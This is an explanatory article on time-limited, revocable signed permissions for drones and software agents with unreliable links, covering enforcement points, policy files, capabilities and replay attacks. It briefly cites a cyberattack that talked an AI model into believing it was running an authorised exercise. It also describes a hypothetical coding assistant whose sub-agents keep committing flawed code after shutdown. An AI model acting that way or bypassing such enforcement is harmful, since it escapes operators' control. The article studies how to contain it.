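# Time-limited, revocable permissions for autonomous agents with unreliable communications

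## What a time-limited permission is, and why a lost link makes it hard to withdraw

A time-limited, revocable permission is a signed record of which autonomous agent may do what, where, under which conditions and until when. The agent can be a survey drone, an unattended sensor or a program that works through a list of tasks on its own. The permission ends at its expiry time unless the signer sends a renewal. The signer can also withdraw it earlier, which technical papers mostly call revocation.

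A renewable, time-limited permission lets people stop an agent they cannot reliably reach, because the agent already carries the expiry time. Over a dependable link they could send a stop command and watch it take effect, but over a poor link the command may never arrive. Designers can instead use a policy file, which is a fixed set of rules, or a capability, which is an unforgeable token that gives its holder a specified right. A renewable permission differs from both because someone must keep replacing it for the work to continue. Most research directly on this problem consists of preprints from 2025 and 2026, largely untested in the field, so it matters whether a claim is a proof, a measurement, a simulation or only a proposal.

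### One drone, one photograph

The running example, which is invented, is a ground station and seven drones surveying a wildfire. The use is realistic. *Computing on the Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop of 47 experts on civilian drones, lists wildfire detection and suppression among the applications that better onboard computing could make possible. It also lists coordination of large fleets over intermittent links as research still to be done, with a timeframe of three to five years.

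Suppose that at 14:00 the ground station sends drone 4 a permission to photograph the northern ridge, from no lower than 60 metres, until 14:10. The ground station is the issuer, the party that signs permissions and may renew, narrow or withdraw them. Drone 4 is the holder. Its flight software plans a path and proposes descending to 80 metres to take a picture. Before that command reaches the motors, a separate component called the enforcement point compares it with the permission. The place and height are within bounds and it is 14:01, so the command goes through. The enforcement point would have blocked a descent to 40 metres.

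The enforcement state is everything the enforcement point consults: the permissions on board, any withdrawals that have arrived, the current time, and the latest epoch number, a counter that only increases and so distinguishes newer instructions from older ones. Because all of this is stored on the drone, the check needs no radio contact, but it also cannot account for anything that has not yet reached the drone.

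One reason to keep the check apart from the software that plans the flight is that anyone who can shape an AI model's inputs may be able to persuade it to ignore its own limits. Burak Oktenli, who writes on the governance of autonomous systems, made this argument in a June 2026 commentary for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He cited a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which the attackers persuaded an AI model that it was running an authorised defensive exercise. He wants the binding check outside the model, at the point of action. *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture* (Campbell, 2026) proposes much the same for military sensing platforms, with a hardened enforcer that the AI cannot bypass, running for instance on its own microcontroller. The preprint has not been peer reviewed and rests on analysis and engineering estimates, with no flight trials. The case for separation is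 still good, but separation protects only against tampering with the check, which can still rely on outdated information even when nobody has tampered with it.

### Ability, permission and legal authority

Drone 4 has the battery and camera it needs to photograph the town next to the fire, so it is technically able to do so, but its permission covers only the ridge. Permission is also separate from legality. In the United States, whether anyone may lawfully fly the survey depends partly on the Federal Aviation Administration's operating rules.

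In a second commentary for the Modern War Institute, published in August 2026, Oktenli distinguishes the last two for weapons. Legal authority belongs to commanders and operators, not to the weapon. The weapon has an "engineering permission state", by which he means the set of actions its software may execute without fresh human input. The same distinction applies to a camera drone.

Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, add that someone has to build the boundary between ability and permission for a machine. A human delegate may understand that being able to do something doesn't make it permitted, but a machine without explicit controls will do whatever it can. They also warn that a credential captures only part of the legal and organisational arrangement behind it, so it can allow too much or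 too little. If an operator enters the wrong coordinates, a correctly signed permission can cover an unlawful flight, and the enforcement point will let it through. A permission can also expire while the aircraft is out of contact behind a ridge, even though the fire service still has the right to survey the fire.

### What a digital signature proves

The ground station uses a private key, which is a secret number, to compute a signature from the contents of the permission. Each drone carries the matching public key and can check the signature without contacting anyone. If somebody changes one digit of the expiry time, the check fails. *Digital Signatures*, an overview from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard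 (DSS)* adds that the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence of who signed, which matters after the flight.

A signature is not evidence that the permission was wise, or that the person at the keyboard had the right to grant it. It also does not establish when it was made. In *Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness*, Barker (2009) warned that a signing time inside a message gives no assurance unless the accuracy of that time can be trusted. NIST (2025) has since proposed withdrawing the document because outside standards bodies now offer fuller guidance on timestamps, but the warning still holds.

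A signature on a permission doesn't show that the permission is still in force. *Application of Public Ledgers to Revocation in Distributed Access Control* (2016) explains that a withdrawal is negative information. A holder asking for access chooses which records to present, and a dishonest one leaves the withdrawal out, so the checker needs an independent way to confirm that no withdrawal exists. Drone 4's enforcement point can't confirm this while it is out of radio contact behind a ridge, even if every component on board is honest.

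Issuers can and should sign withdrawals too. In *Quantum-Resilient, PUF-Based, and Anonymity-Preserving Authentication and Key Agreement Scheme for UAV Networks* (2026), the ground station raises an epoch counter, signs a message naming the excluded drone and broadcasts it to the fleet. All the drones share a group key for encrypted broadcasts, so a captured drone could encrypt a fake withdrawal. The others would reject it because it would lack the ground station's signature. Signing protects against forged withdrawals but doesn't help a drone that the broadcast never reaches.

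### How bad the links get

Military writers write about disconnected, intermittent and low-bandwidth conditions. Campbell divides these conditions into three grades, intended as design categories, and gives an example platform for each.

| Grade | Time without contact | Bandwidth | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent | Minutes to hours | Bursts of kilobits per second | Drone swarm |
| Extended | Hours to days | Sporadic kilobits per second | Maritime patrol |
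| Prolonged | Days to weeks | Bits per second, when an opportunity arises | Ground sensor |

The bandwidth column matters because a slow link can delay a withdrawal even while the link is up. The drone scheme above uses ML-DSA-44, which produces signatures of 2,420 bytes. Sending the signature alone takes about 19 seconds at one kilobit per second and 32 minutes at ten bits per second.

On an ordinary day, each drone in the wildfire fleet has a standing link to the ground station, with outages that average 4 minutes. On a bad day there is no standing link, and any given pair among the seven drones and the ground station comes into range once every 20 minutes on average. The ground station then meets some drone about every 3 minutes, but its direct contacts with drone 4 are 20 minutes apart on average. At any moment the fleet may be in partition, meaning that a break in communications has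 left groups of agents unable to reach each other or the issuer. Both kinds of day belong to Campbell's mildest grade, and a sensor that goes weeks without contact is much harder to govern.

### The ambiguity of silence

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) compares withdrawing permissions to a familiar problem in computer hardware. When several processors keep local copies of a value in shared memory and one of them changes the value, the other copies become out of date. Similarly, the permission on drone 4 is a copy, made at 14:00, of a decision that the ground station can still change.

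Suppose drone 4 passes behind the ridge at 14:02 and its link drops. At 14:03 the fire service calls in a helicopter to drop water, and the operator broadcasts a withdrawal of the permission, which does not reach drone 4. At 14:04 the flight software proposes another photograph.

If there had been no helicopter that afternoon, the operator would have had no reason to withdraw the permission, but the ridge would still have blocked the radio. At 14:04 the enforcement state on the drone would be the same in both cases: a valid permission with six minutes left, no withdrawal on file, and two minutes of silence. Any rule that uses only this state has to produce the same decision with or without the helicopter. Continuing would leave the drone in the helicopter's way in the first case, while stopping would lose part of the fleet's survey for no reason in the second. Choosing at random only divides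 the errors between the two cases, and a stronger signature scheme doesn't help because there is no message to check.

The drone could use its terrain map to work out that ridges cause outages, which is useful evidence about why the link dropped but hardly any evidence about what the operator did afterwards. Operators can change their minds during a harmless outage as easily as during any other. In a contested setting, an adversary can also cause the same silence on purpose by jamming the link.

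The issuer has a similar problem. It can ask for an acknowledgement, which confirms that the withdrawal arrived. If none comes back, either the withdrawal or the reply was lost, and the issuer can't tell which. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) states the limit more generally: two remote executions can produce identical observations even though only one of them will have a further effect, so an observer with only those observations can't tell them apart. Its protocol returns "indeterminate" in such cases, which seems right.

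An older, related result comes from the theory of distributed computing. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved that a group of processes cannot be sure of reaching agreement under certain conditions, one of which is that no process can tell whether another has died or is only running very slowly. They studied a different problem from withdrawal, and they assumed that processes have no synchronised clocks and so cannot use time-outs. Drones do have clocks, and a permission's expiry depends on them.

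Drone 4 cannot tell from its clock whether the issuer has withdrawn its permission, but an expiry time lets the issuer fix in advance when the drone will stop if the link is still down. Write *T* for the expiry time, *w* for the time of a withdrawal that the drone misses, and *r* for the time the link returns. If *w* falls before *T*, unwanted work continues for min(*T*, *r*) − *w*. If the issuer never withdrew the permission, the needless stop lasts max(0, *r* − *T*). With expiry at 14:10 and the link back at 14:15, the helicopter has to allow for drone 4 for seven minutes after a withdrawal at 14:03. If there was no withdrawal, the drone loses five minutes of surveying. Had the outage lasted the usual 4 minutes, the link would have returned at 14:06, so the overrun would have been three minutes and there would have been no needless stop.

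A permission lapses when it expires without being renewed, and a lapse the issuer did not intend is a false lapse. The exposure window is the longest time an agent can keep acting after the issuer has decided to stop it. Here it is ten minutes plus any clock error, since the operator might change course just after signing. In a long outage, each minute added to the permission adds about a minute of possible unwanted work and removes about a minute of possible needless standstill. If the link drops just after the permission arrives and stays down for half an hour, a ten-minute permission risks ten minutes of unwanted work and up to twenty minutes of needless standstill. A twenty-minute permission risks twenty minutes of unwanted work and up to ten minutes of standstill.

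A time limit lets the issuer plan without any reply from the drone. The fire service can hold the helicopter until 14:10, plus a margin for clock error and for the drone to get out of the way. An aircraft cannot simply stop, so when the permission lapses, the drone has to switch to some fallback behaviour, such as flying home. The guarantee is only as reliable as the drone's clock and its enforcement point.

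Some authors would have the enforcement point refuse an action when authorisation is uncertain. Bucci and Lu hold that an action needs a positive finding that it is authorised, even during a network outage. If an unexpired permission counts as such a finding, an outage alone blocks nothing until the permission expires. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), a design for AI agents that manage computing infrastructure, is stricter. Its enforcement point rejects every high-consequence action when it cannot obtain current information about withdrawals, even if the certificate is valid. That looks like the better rule for a drone about to enter a helicopter's airspace, but applying it to every photograph would ground the wildfire fleet for most of a day with poor communications.

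### The same problem without radios

Software agents in data centres have the same problem. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that has started 50 sub-agents to patch a company's software, each with an access token valid for one hour. The assistant begins to write patches with security flaws, and the operator shuts it down, but the sub-agents keep committing code until their tokens expire. The enforcement point here is usually in the service that receives the requests, and the critical link is between that service and the system that tracks withdrawals. An outage of the control system, a failure at the identity provider or a rate limit can cut that link.

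Deochake's remedy ties each credential to a heartbeat, a small signed message that the parent agent sends at regular intervals. The service refuses any sub-agent that cannot show a recent one. He acknowledges that the service cannot distinguish a parent cut off by a network fault from one whose operator has shut it down, and his design stops the sub-agents in both cases.

The choice is more pressing for software because software acts faster. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* estimates the number of unauthorised operations before a credential expires as the agent's rate of action multiplied by the credential's lifetime. Drone 4 might take a few dozen unwanted photographs in ten minutes. At ten calls a second, a software agent would make 36,000 calls in the hour its token lasts.

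## Choosing between a policy file, a capability and a renewable permission

A ten-minute permission is one way to put limits on board a drone before its link fails. An operator could also load a fixed file of rules before take-off, or give the drone a token that never expires. The three differ in how the operator can change the limits later and in what the drone does if it never receives the change.

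### Rules loaded before take-off

Robots already use signed policy files. Many run on ROS 2, the second version of the open-source Robot Operating System. In this framework, separate programs called nodes exchange messages on named topics. For example, a camera node publishes pictures on one topic, and a mapping node subscribes to it. ROS 2 sends these messages through the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a standard from the Object Management Group (OMG), an industry body. OMG adopted version 1.2 of the standard's security rules in June 2024 (OMG, *DDS SECURITY*, 2024).

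The ROS 2 design documents require two signed files for each participant, the network identity under which nodes communicate. One sets the security rules for the whole network, and the other lists what that participant may do. The ROS 2 tutorial *Setting access controls* includes a complete permissions file, which names the holder, sets a validity period, lists the topics the holder may publish or subscribe to, and denies everything else by default. The ROS 2 security pages explain that the other participants check the signature against their own copy of the signing authority's certificate, so the authority can be offline.

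Such a file looks much like drone 4's permission, but the sample is valid for about ten years, from June 2021 to May 2031. To change it, an administrator edits the text, signs it again with the authority's private key and launches the node. The file controls messages and cannot specify locations, so barring a drone from part of the map would mean routing the relevant flight commands through a topic that the file can close.

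It is less clear what happens when the expiry date arrives while the robot is running. Cyclone DDS, one implementation of the standard, checks the validity period before it creates a participant, according to a copy of its manual on Rust Digger. In OMG's *Handling expiration of Permissions or Certificates during operation* (2017), Clark Tucker of Twin Oaks Computing asked what should happen if the date passes after that. He saw two main options, letting the participants carry on or cutting them off, and thought vendors could probably choose. OMG merged his question into another issue. The resolution, *OCSP stapling to enhance certificate status checking during handshake* (2017), lets a participant attach a recent statement that its certificate is still good, but leaves the handling of expired certificates to implementers. Anyone relying on an expiry date in a DDS file should therefore test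 whether their chosen product enforces it while the system is running.

Replacement has the same gap. Gerardo Pardo-Castellote of Real-Time Innovations (RTI), a DDS vendor, reported in June 2025 that the standard specifies no way for a running system to renew its certificates and permission documents across different vendors' products. His entry in OMG's *DDS Security — Open Issues* was still open that December. OMG's *Support dynamic certificates and permissions*, planned for version 1.3 of the standard, would add functions for passing a new permission credential to participants that are already connected. RTI's *Security Plugins* manual documents the company's own procedures for renewing and revoking certificates dynamically. The need to restart is therefore a limitation of particular products, and a designer can build a policy file that reloads while the system is running.

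Installing a new policy file also has to cancel the old one. Deng, Xu and colleagues found in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* (2022) that, in the ROS 2 versions they studied, new permissions took effect only after a relaunch and old signed files remained valid. The maintainers responded with instructions for revoking files by hand.

### Fixed rules that respond to changing data

A rule can stay the same while the facts it refers to change. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for writing such rules. A Cedar rule permits or forbids an action on a resource and can depend on data supplied with the request, such as the current time. For the wildfire fleet, a rule might permit photographs of a sector only while the drone's heat sensor reads below 60 °C. The enforcement point would start refusing photographs when the fire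 arrived, without a message from anyone.

Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides every rule that permits it. The same request, data and rules always produce the same decision. Because the language is deliberately restricted, a tool can also translate a set of rules into logical formulas and check a claim about them against every possible request. When Cutler and colleagues rewrote a rule in an example to-do-list application to stop interns from creating lists, the tool found that interns could no longer look up the lists they already owned. Translating and solving such questions took 75.1 milliseconds on average. Before take-off, a fire service could use the same method to check whether any request would let a drone fly over the town.

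Even a well-analysed rule can fail when data is missing. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar's authoriser ignores any rule that produces an error. Suppose one rule permits all photographs of sector A and another forbids them above 60 °C. If the temperature sensor fails, the second rule produces an error and is ignored, so the drone keeps photographing. Cedar's validator can require the rule to check that an optional reading exists before using it. This prevents the error, but the drone still keeps photographing, because a rule that forbids photographs "if there is a reading and it is above 60" doesn't apply when there is no reading. It is safer to put the condition in the first rule, so that it permits photographs only if there is a reading and it is below 60. If a drone will often lose its data sources, all its important conditions should be written this way.

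The enforcement point also has to keep checking after an action has begun. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a separate rule-enforcement layer for robots in 1,000 randomised simulation trials. It intercepted 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions. The comparison methods were about as good at filtering actions in advance, but they detected none of the violations that developed during execution. The new layer detected 61.3 per cent of these, so even in simulation it missed more than a third.

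*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a standard policy file for AI agents. A card has start and end dates and a list of rules, each of which allows an action, denies it or requires escalation to a person. Any change produces a new version, which someone must approve. A card can also contain exceptions with their own expiry times, such as a remote clinic's twelve-hour override, which two people must approve. An agent that is out of contact has to treat "requires escalation" as "deny" until the link returns, because nobody can answer.

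Mavračić's software checks a card's structure and internal consistency. Future work would translate cards into a language such as Cedar, which would allow analysis of what the rules mean. In his banking example, the printed rules allow low-risk payments of up to 2,000 to known payees and send a first payment of 1,000 or more to a supervisor, but none covers a low-risk first payment of 500. The printed rules are only a selection, so the full card may cover it, and an automated search would show whether it does. The proposal includes worked examples but no field test.

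*Boundary Crossing*, a post by the same author, Mavračić, for his company, describes an invented scenario in which three military drones use cards over a contested coast. The drones apply a signed rule update that arrived 47 seconds earlier, with no redeployment or downtime. This is a reasonable picture of a file that reloads in flight, but none of the drones loses its link.

### Tokens that carry their own authority

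With a policy file, the enforcement point looks up what an agent may do, whereas with a capability, the agent presents a token that is itself the authority if it is valid. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described capabilities in 1966 for computers that run several programs at once. The operating system can keep programs from forging tokens on a single computer, and cryptography prevents forgery across a network.

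Capabilities are useful in a partition because a holder can pass on a right without asking the issuer. Suppose drone 6 is acting as a radio relay, and drone 4 holds a token for sending pictures through it. Drone 5 flies in to help, and neither it nor drone 4 can reach the ground station. Drone 4 can give drone 5 a copy of the token, and drone 6 will accept it.

Drone 4 may want to pass on less than it has. Macaroons, a form of token that Arnar Birgisson and colleagues at Google introduced in 2014, let it add restrictions that nobody further down the line can remove. The issuer and drone 6 share a secret key *K*. To make the token, the issuer picks an identifier *n* and computes a tag from both:

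*t*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *n*)

HMAC is a standard function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can produce the code without the key, or work back from the code to the key. To add the restriction *c*₁, "pictures of sector A only", drone 4 uses the old tag as the key for a new one:

*t*₁ = HMAC(*t*₀, *c*₁)

It gives drone 5 the identifier, the restriction and *t*₁, but not *t*₀. Drone 5 can add a further restriction in the same way, such as "before minute 25". It can't remove *c*₁, because it would need *t*₀ to make a valid token without *c*₁. Drone 6 recomputes the chain from *K*, compares the result with the token's final tag and checks that the request meets every restriction.

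Any device that checks a macaroon must hold *K*, which also lets it make new ones. That suits a single relay or map server, but if all seven drones check tokens, one captured drone could forge tokens for the whole fleet. Giving each drone its own key prevents this, but then drone 5 cannot check a token made for drone 4. Public-key signatures avoid both problems but make messages longer, because each delegation adds a signature.

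Withdrawing a capability is harder than granting it, because a copied token looks exactly like the original and the issuer may not know how many copies exist. One remedy is to use an intermediary. Drone 4 receives a token for a small program that forwards its requests to the relay, rather than a token for the relay itself, and the issuer can switch that program off. The other remedy is to have the resource refuse the token, for instance by changing *K* on drone 6. Either way, one message to the program or the resource stops every copy, including those the issuer doesn't know about.

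That message still has to reach the forwarding program, so it matters a great deal where the program runs. If it runs at the ground station, the operator can always switch it off, but drone 4 loses its right whenever the link drops, even for an ordinary four-minute outage. If it runs on drone 4, the drone keeps its right during an outage, but the operator can't withdraw it until the link returns. The relay on drone 6 is a good case because drone 6 stays in contact when the drones using the relay do not, so the operator can still withdraw their access. The operator can't do this for drone 4's own camera, because the resource, the holder and the enforcement point are all behind the ridge.

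### A capability with a short life

A renewable permission is a capability with an expiry time, stated conditions and a named holder. Nearly everything in drone 4's permission could go into a macaroon as restrictions: only this drone, only the northern ridge, no lower than 60 metres, only until 14:10. The issuer can end the permission by not renewing it, without reaching an intermediary or the resource.

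Policy files and renewable permissions differ in degree. If the ROS 2 sample were valid for ten minutes, and the running software accepted replacements and enforced the expiry time, it would be a renewable permission for messages. A renewable permission that lasts for the whole flight is in practice a policy file. The designer is therefore choosing how long authority should last without a new message from the issuer, whether holders may pass it on, and how much of its content to settle before take-off.

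| | Policy file | Capability with no expiry | Renewable permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to narrow authority over a link that works | Seconds if the software reloads rules in flight; otherwise a restart | Seconds, if the issuer can reach the place that checks the token | Seconds for an early replacement; otherwise at expiry |
| Behaviour in a partition | Old rules stay in force | Token stays valid wherever the news has not arrived | Continues until expiry, then lapses |
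| Traffic during operation | None unless the rules change | None unless someone grants or withdraws a right | Regular renewals for every holder |
| Offline delegation | Normally none, since a new file needs the authority's key | Yes, possibly without the issuer's knowledge | Possible if the format supports it, up to the original expiry |
| Analysis before deployment | Easiest, because all the rules exist in advance | Hard, because rights depend on who passes what to whom | Partial, because the issuer decides the contents later |
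| Typical failure | An outdated rule goes on applying | A forgotten copy goes on working | A lost link stops wanted work |

### Minute 12

Suppose the fleet takes off again to survey several sectors. Sector A is the slope nearest the fire, and drones 2 and 4 both have authority to photograph it. Drone 4 loses its link from minute 9 to minute 31. At minute 12 the fire front enters sector A, and the operator wants both drones out.

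Drone 2 is in contact, so the operator first sends it an ordinary command to leave. The form of authority matters if the flight software ignores the command or later plans a route back. With a policy file, the operator must edit the rules, get them signed and send them. If the software reloads files in flight, this takes about as long as the approval. If it needs a restart, drone 2 probably has to land first, and until then the enforcement point would still let it back into the sector. With an open-ended capability, the operator tells drone 2's enforcement point to stop accepting the token. With a renewable permission, the operator sends an early replacement that leaves out sector A. The enforcement point must also discard the earlier permission, because a narrower permission does not cancel a wider one that is still in date. An epoch number shows which permission is newer.

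Drone 4 receives none of this. Under a policy file valid for the whole flight, it keeps its authority over sector A until minute 31, nineteen minutes after the operator's decision. An open-ended capability gives the same result, and if drone 4 has passed a copy to drone 5, the operator has two drones to find. If the ground station instead renews ten-minute permissions every four minutes, and drone 4 received its last one at minute 8, its authority ends at minute 18, six minutes after the decision.

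The result changes if the fire stops short of sector A and the operator never wants the drones out. The policy file and the open-ended capability then have no drawback, while the renewable permission halts drone 4's survey at minute 18 and wastes thirteen minutes. In the original case, a policy file with the heat rule could work better than all the others, because it would stop the photographs as soon as drone 4's own sensor registered the fire. It would not respond to a helicopter, or to any other reason for clearing the sector that the drone cannot sense.

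### What a fixed file does better

The fire service can take its time reviewing a fixed file with a lawyer and a pilot, and can use a tool to search it for gaps. Nobody can review in advance the permissions that an operator will write under pressure at minute 12. Reviewers can check the software that issues those permissions and the template they follow, but not the operator's judgement in writing each one.

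A fixed file also keeps working when messages are missed, whereas an adversary who jams the radio for longer than ten minutes can halt every drone that depends on renewals, without breaking any cryptography. A fleet using a file that is valid for years needs only a rough idea of the time, but a fault in drone 4's clock could extend a ten-minute permission or end it early.

Renewals also use the link. Each post-quantum signature takes about 19 seconds to send at one kilobit per second, so separate renewals for seven drones take more than two minutes. Sending them every four minutes would use more than half of the link's capacity, not counting pictures or the contents of the permissions. Shorter signatures or a single renewal for the whole fleet would greatly reduce this, but a fixed file requires no transmissions.

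A policy file also keeps the signing key safer, because the issuing authority can sign the file once and then lock the key away. A ground station that renews permissions every few minutes has to keep a signing key available throughout the flight, so an intruder who takes over the station can use it.

### Fixed limits around a renewable permission

These advantages are good reasons to keep a policy file, and a designer can combine it with renewable permissions. Let *F* be the set of actions that the fixed file allows and *P* the set that the current permission allows. The enforcement point allows an action only if it is in both *F* and *P* and the permission has not expired. A renewal can change *P* but cannot allow an action outside *F*. In Cedar, the designer would write the fixed limits as "forbid" rules, because these override any "permit" rule added later.

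For the wildfire fleet, *F* might exclude the town, set the 60-metre minimum height and cover only the area where the fire service may fly. If an operator types the wrong coordinates and signs a permission to fly over the town, the enforcement point blocks the flight. The same limits hold if somebody steals the ground station's key. Reviewers can also prove a property of *F* once, and it will hold for every permission the operator might sign, provided that the enforcement point works and has correct data.

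The combination does not help drone 4 at minute 12. Sector A had to be inside *F* because the drones took off to photograph it. The permission still runs until minute 18, and the lost link still stops useful work after that. Any rule the operator may need to tighten during the flight has to be in the renewable part, where outages cause both kinds of error. The combined design limits the harm a mistaken or forged permission can cause, but it does not change the exposure window.

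It also adds a way to fail. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a preprint by the founder's company about software agents, ties each approval to one exact action, one version of the policy and a snapshot of the system's state. The approval expires, and the program that receives it does not act if it was issued under an outdated policy. In tests on a single computer, none of 50,000 attempts to use an outdated policy version succeeded, and the system denied or deferred the action in all 200 trials that simulated a timeout or a shutdown. Half the decisions took 2.24 milliseconds or less. These figures are good evidence that the check is fast, but the tests did not involve a network that could fail.

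In a fleet, that strictness could ground healthy drones. If the ground station moves to version 13 of the fixed limits while drone 4 is away with version 12, a renewal relayed to drone 4 may specify a version it doesn't have, and the drone would reject a permission that everyone wanted it to use. The simplest solution is to change *F* only between flights, when every drone is on the ground and the operator can confirm which version each one carries. Fatmi's approvals for single actions would also have to come from a program on board, since a drone behind the ridge can't ask the ground station about each photograph.

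The fixed policy file should also permanently allow some actions, such as returning to base and avoiding a collision. If every action needed a current permission, a drone whose permission had lapsed would not be allowed even to fly home.

### When a plain policy file is enough

A policy file is enough when nothing the operator could plausibly learn during the mission would make them want to stop the agent before the file, the battery or the agent's own sensors do. For example, if a drone over a clear hillside has fifteen minutes of battery, a ten-minute permission would shorten the worst case by only five minutes. A file is also enough if every action that matters goes through a service the operator can reach, because the operator can withdraw access there even if the agent is out of contact.

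An unattended soil temperature sensor that is out of contact for weeks hardly needs a renewable permission. The permission would have to last for weeks to be useful, and a lapse would stop a harmless instrument from reporting. If the sensor also controlled a valve, it would need one, because an outdated instruction could flood a field.

A policy file would be enough for the wildfire fleet to photograph ground that is already burnt and closed to other aircraft. Sector A needs the renewable permission, because a helicopter can enter it at short notice and drone 4 cannot sense the decision to send one.

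## Writing and signing the permission

While drone 4 is behind the ridge, its enforcement point can't receive clarification about a permission, so the permission has to state everything explicitly. The full permission that the ground station sends at 14:00 might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Issuer | Ground station, signing key GS-2 |
| Holder | Drone 4, public key D4-7 |
| Allowed actions | Fly; take photographs |
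| Area | Northern ridge, blocks N1 to N6, at least 60 metres above the ground |
| Start | 14 August 2026, 14:00:00 UTC |
| End | 14 August 2026, 14:10:00 UTC |
| Conditions | Photograph only with a heat reading under five seconds old and below 60 °C |
| Epoch number | 31 |
| Governing policy | Fixed limits, version 12, fingerprint 7be140c9… |
| Fallback behaviour | Stop photographing and fly home by the eastern route |
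| Signature | Covers every line above |

### What goes wrong without each field

If the permission named no holder, any drone that overheard the broadcast could use it, and drones 4 and 5 might both set off for the same ridge. The enforcement point on board drone 4 needs only the holder's name. If drone 4 shows the permission to another machine, such as the relay on drone 6, it must also prove its identity by signing its request with the private key that matches the public key in the permission.

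The permission needs to state the allowed actions in a fixed vocabulary. If it used a loose word such as "survey", the flight software could treat dropping a ground sensor as part of the job. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), a proposal for software agents, bans natural language from the fields that set an agent's scope and denies every operation those fields don't list.

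The area needs a height reference as well as a boundary. If the ridge is 900 metres above sea level, a minimum height of 60 metres above sea level has no effect there.

A start time matters when the operator signs a permission in advance. Suppose the operator signs at 13:50 for a slope that a crewed aircraft will leave at 14:00. Without a start time, drone 4 could arrive while the aircraft is still there. The permission also needs an end time, because otherwise only a message could stop the drone, and the link may be down. Both times need a date, or someone who recorded the permission today could reuse it tomorrow afternoon.

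Conditions cover facts that can change after signing. McPhillips (2026), in *AgentEnvelope*, gives the example of a robot with a signed instruction to collect a trolley from a particular bay. If somebody moves the trolley, the signature is still valid but the instruction no longer makes sense. For drone 4, the heat limit is such a condition. If an enforcement point with old software doesn't recognise a new kind of condition, the safe response is to reject the whole permission. Kroehl (2026), in *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)*, makes this the default and lets a verifier skip an unfamiliar condition only if the issuer has marked it as optional.

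Without an epoch number, drone 4 would have to go by the order of arrival, and relays can deliver messages in the wrong order.

A fingerprint is a short value that a hash function computes from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the fingerprint. The operator writes the permission assuming version 12 of the fixed limits. Without a fingerprint to check, if drone 4 still carried version 11, with an older boundary around the town, it would apply different limits and nobody would notice. Nelson has a user sign a fingerprint of the instructions that a company will give its AI agent, so the check fails if the company later changes them.

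Without a fallback in the permission, the flight software would determine what happened at 14:10, and the drone might hover over the fire until its battery ran down. The operator signs a fallback with each permission because the safe route home changes during the day. The direct route from the ridge may cross the helicopter's path at 14:10 and be clear an hour later.

The enforcement point uses the issuer field to select a public key and look up what that issuer may grant. A neighbouring crew's ground station might be on the trusted list because it relays messages. If the list did not limit what each issuer could grant, that station could sign a permission for the northern ridge.

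The signature has to cover all of this. If it left out the fallback, whoever controlled a relay could change the fallback to send drone 4 home through the helicopter's path. The signer and the checker must also agree on the exact bytes, because the same fields in a different order would produce a different signature. Nelson sorts the fields, removes the spaces and sends the resulting text with the signature. Kroehl signs the text exactly as the issuer transmits it. Either way, the enforcement point can check the signature before it interprets the contents.

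### The checks, in order

When a permission arrives, the enforcement point on drone 4 should:

1. Check the signature with the public key on file for the named issuer.
2. Confirm that this issuer may grant these actions in this area.
3. Compare the holder with drone 4's own identity.
4. Compare the policy fingerprint with that of the fixed limits on board.
5. Compare the epoch number with the highest one accepted so far, and reject a lower number, or a different permission with the same number.

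It then stores the permission and the new epoch number, and discards the older permission. Before every action, it should:

6. Look for a withdrawal.
7. Confirm that the current time is between the start and the end.
8. Confirm that the action and the place are within both the permission and the fixed limits.
9. Check the present conditions, which here means the heat reading.

The first five results don't change while the permission is in storage, so there is no need to repeat those checks for each photograph, which saves some time. Campbell estimates from published benchmarks that checking one quantum-resistant signature takes 15 to 25 milliseconds on a small microcontroller, give or take half. He estimates that comparing an action with its limits takes 1 to 5 milliseconds. Conditions are checked last because they can change fastest, and the gap between the check and the action should be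 short.

Any failed check blocks the action, so the order of the checks hardly affects which actions go ahead, but it does affect what is stored. If the enforcement point recorded the epoch number before checking the signature, a stranger could send a forged permission numbered 9,999. The drone would reject the forgery but keep the number, and would then refuse every genuine permission that followed. Nelson's list of fifteen checks begins with revocation, ahead of the signature. That order is harmless because the revocation check can only refuse an action and changes nothing in storage.

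### Replay, rollback and freeze

A copied message has the same valid signature as the original, so an attacker with a radio can do damage without forging anything.

Replay means sending a genuine message again. Replaying the 14:00 permission at 14:05 achieves nothing, because drone 4 already holds it. But if the permission allowed drone 4 to drop one marker flare, each replay could release another. The enforcement point therefore has to record each use in memory that survives a restart. McPhillips acknowledges that checking a signature offline doesn't show whether somebody has already used the authority. Nelson includes a replay check, but the draft describes it inconsistently. According to the prose, the check blocks two simultaneous uses of a receipt, but in the pseudocode it blocks every use after the first in a session.

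Rollback means presenting an older permission that is still valid. Suppose the operator calls in the helicopter at 14:03 and narrows drone 4's area to blocks N1 to N3 in a new permission with epoch number 32, which drone 4 receives. At 14:05 a captured relay resends the 14:00 permission, which has epoch number 31. Its signature is genuine and it has five minutes left, but drone 4 rejects it because 31 is lower than 32. The same check would also catch an old permission that a slow relay delivered late by accident.

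In a freeze, the relay holds back permission 32 and keeps passing on permission 31. Drone 4 never receives the higher epoch number, so it can't detect that permission 31 is out of date. The expiry time limits the damage, because permission 31 ends at 14:10 whatever the relay does.

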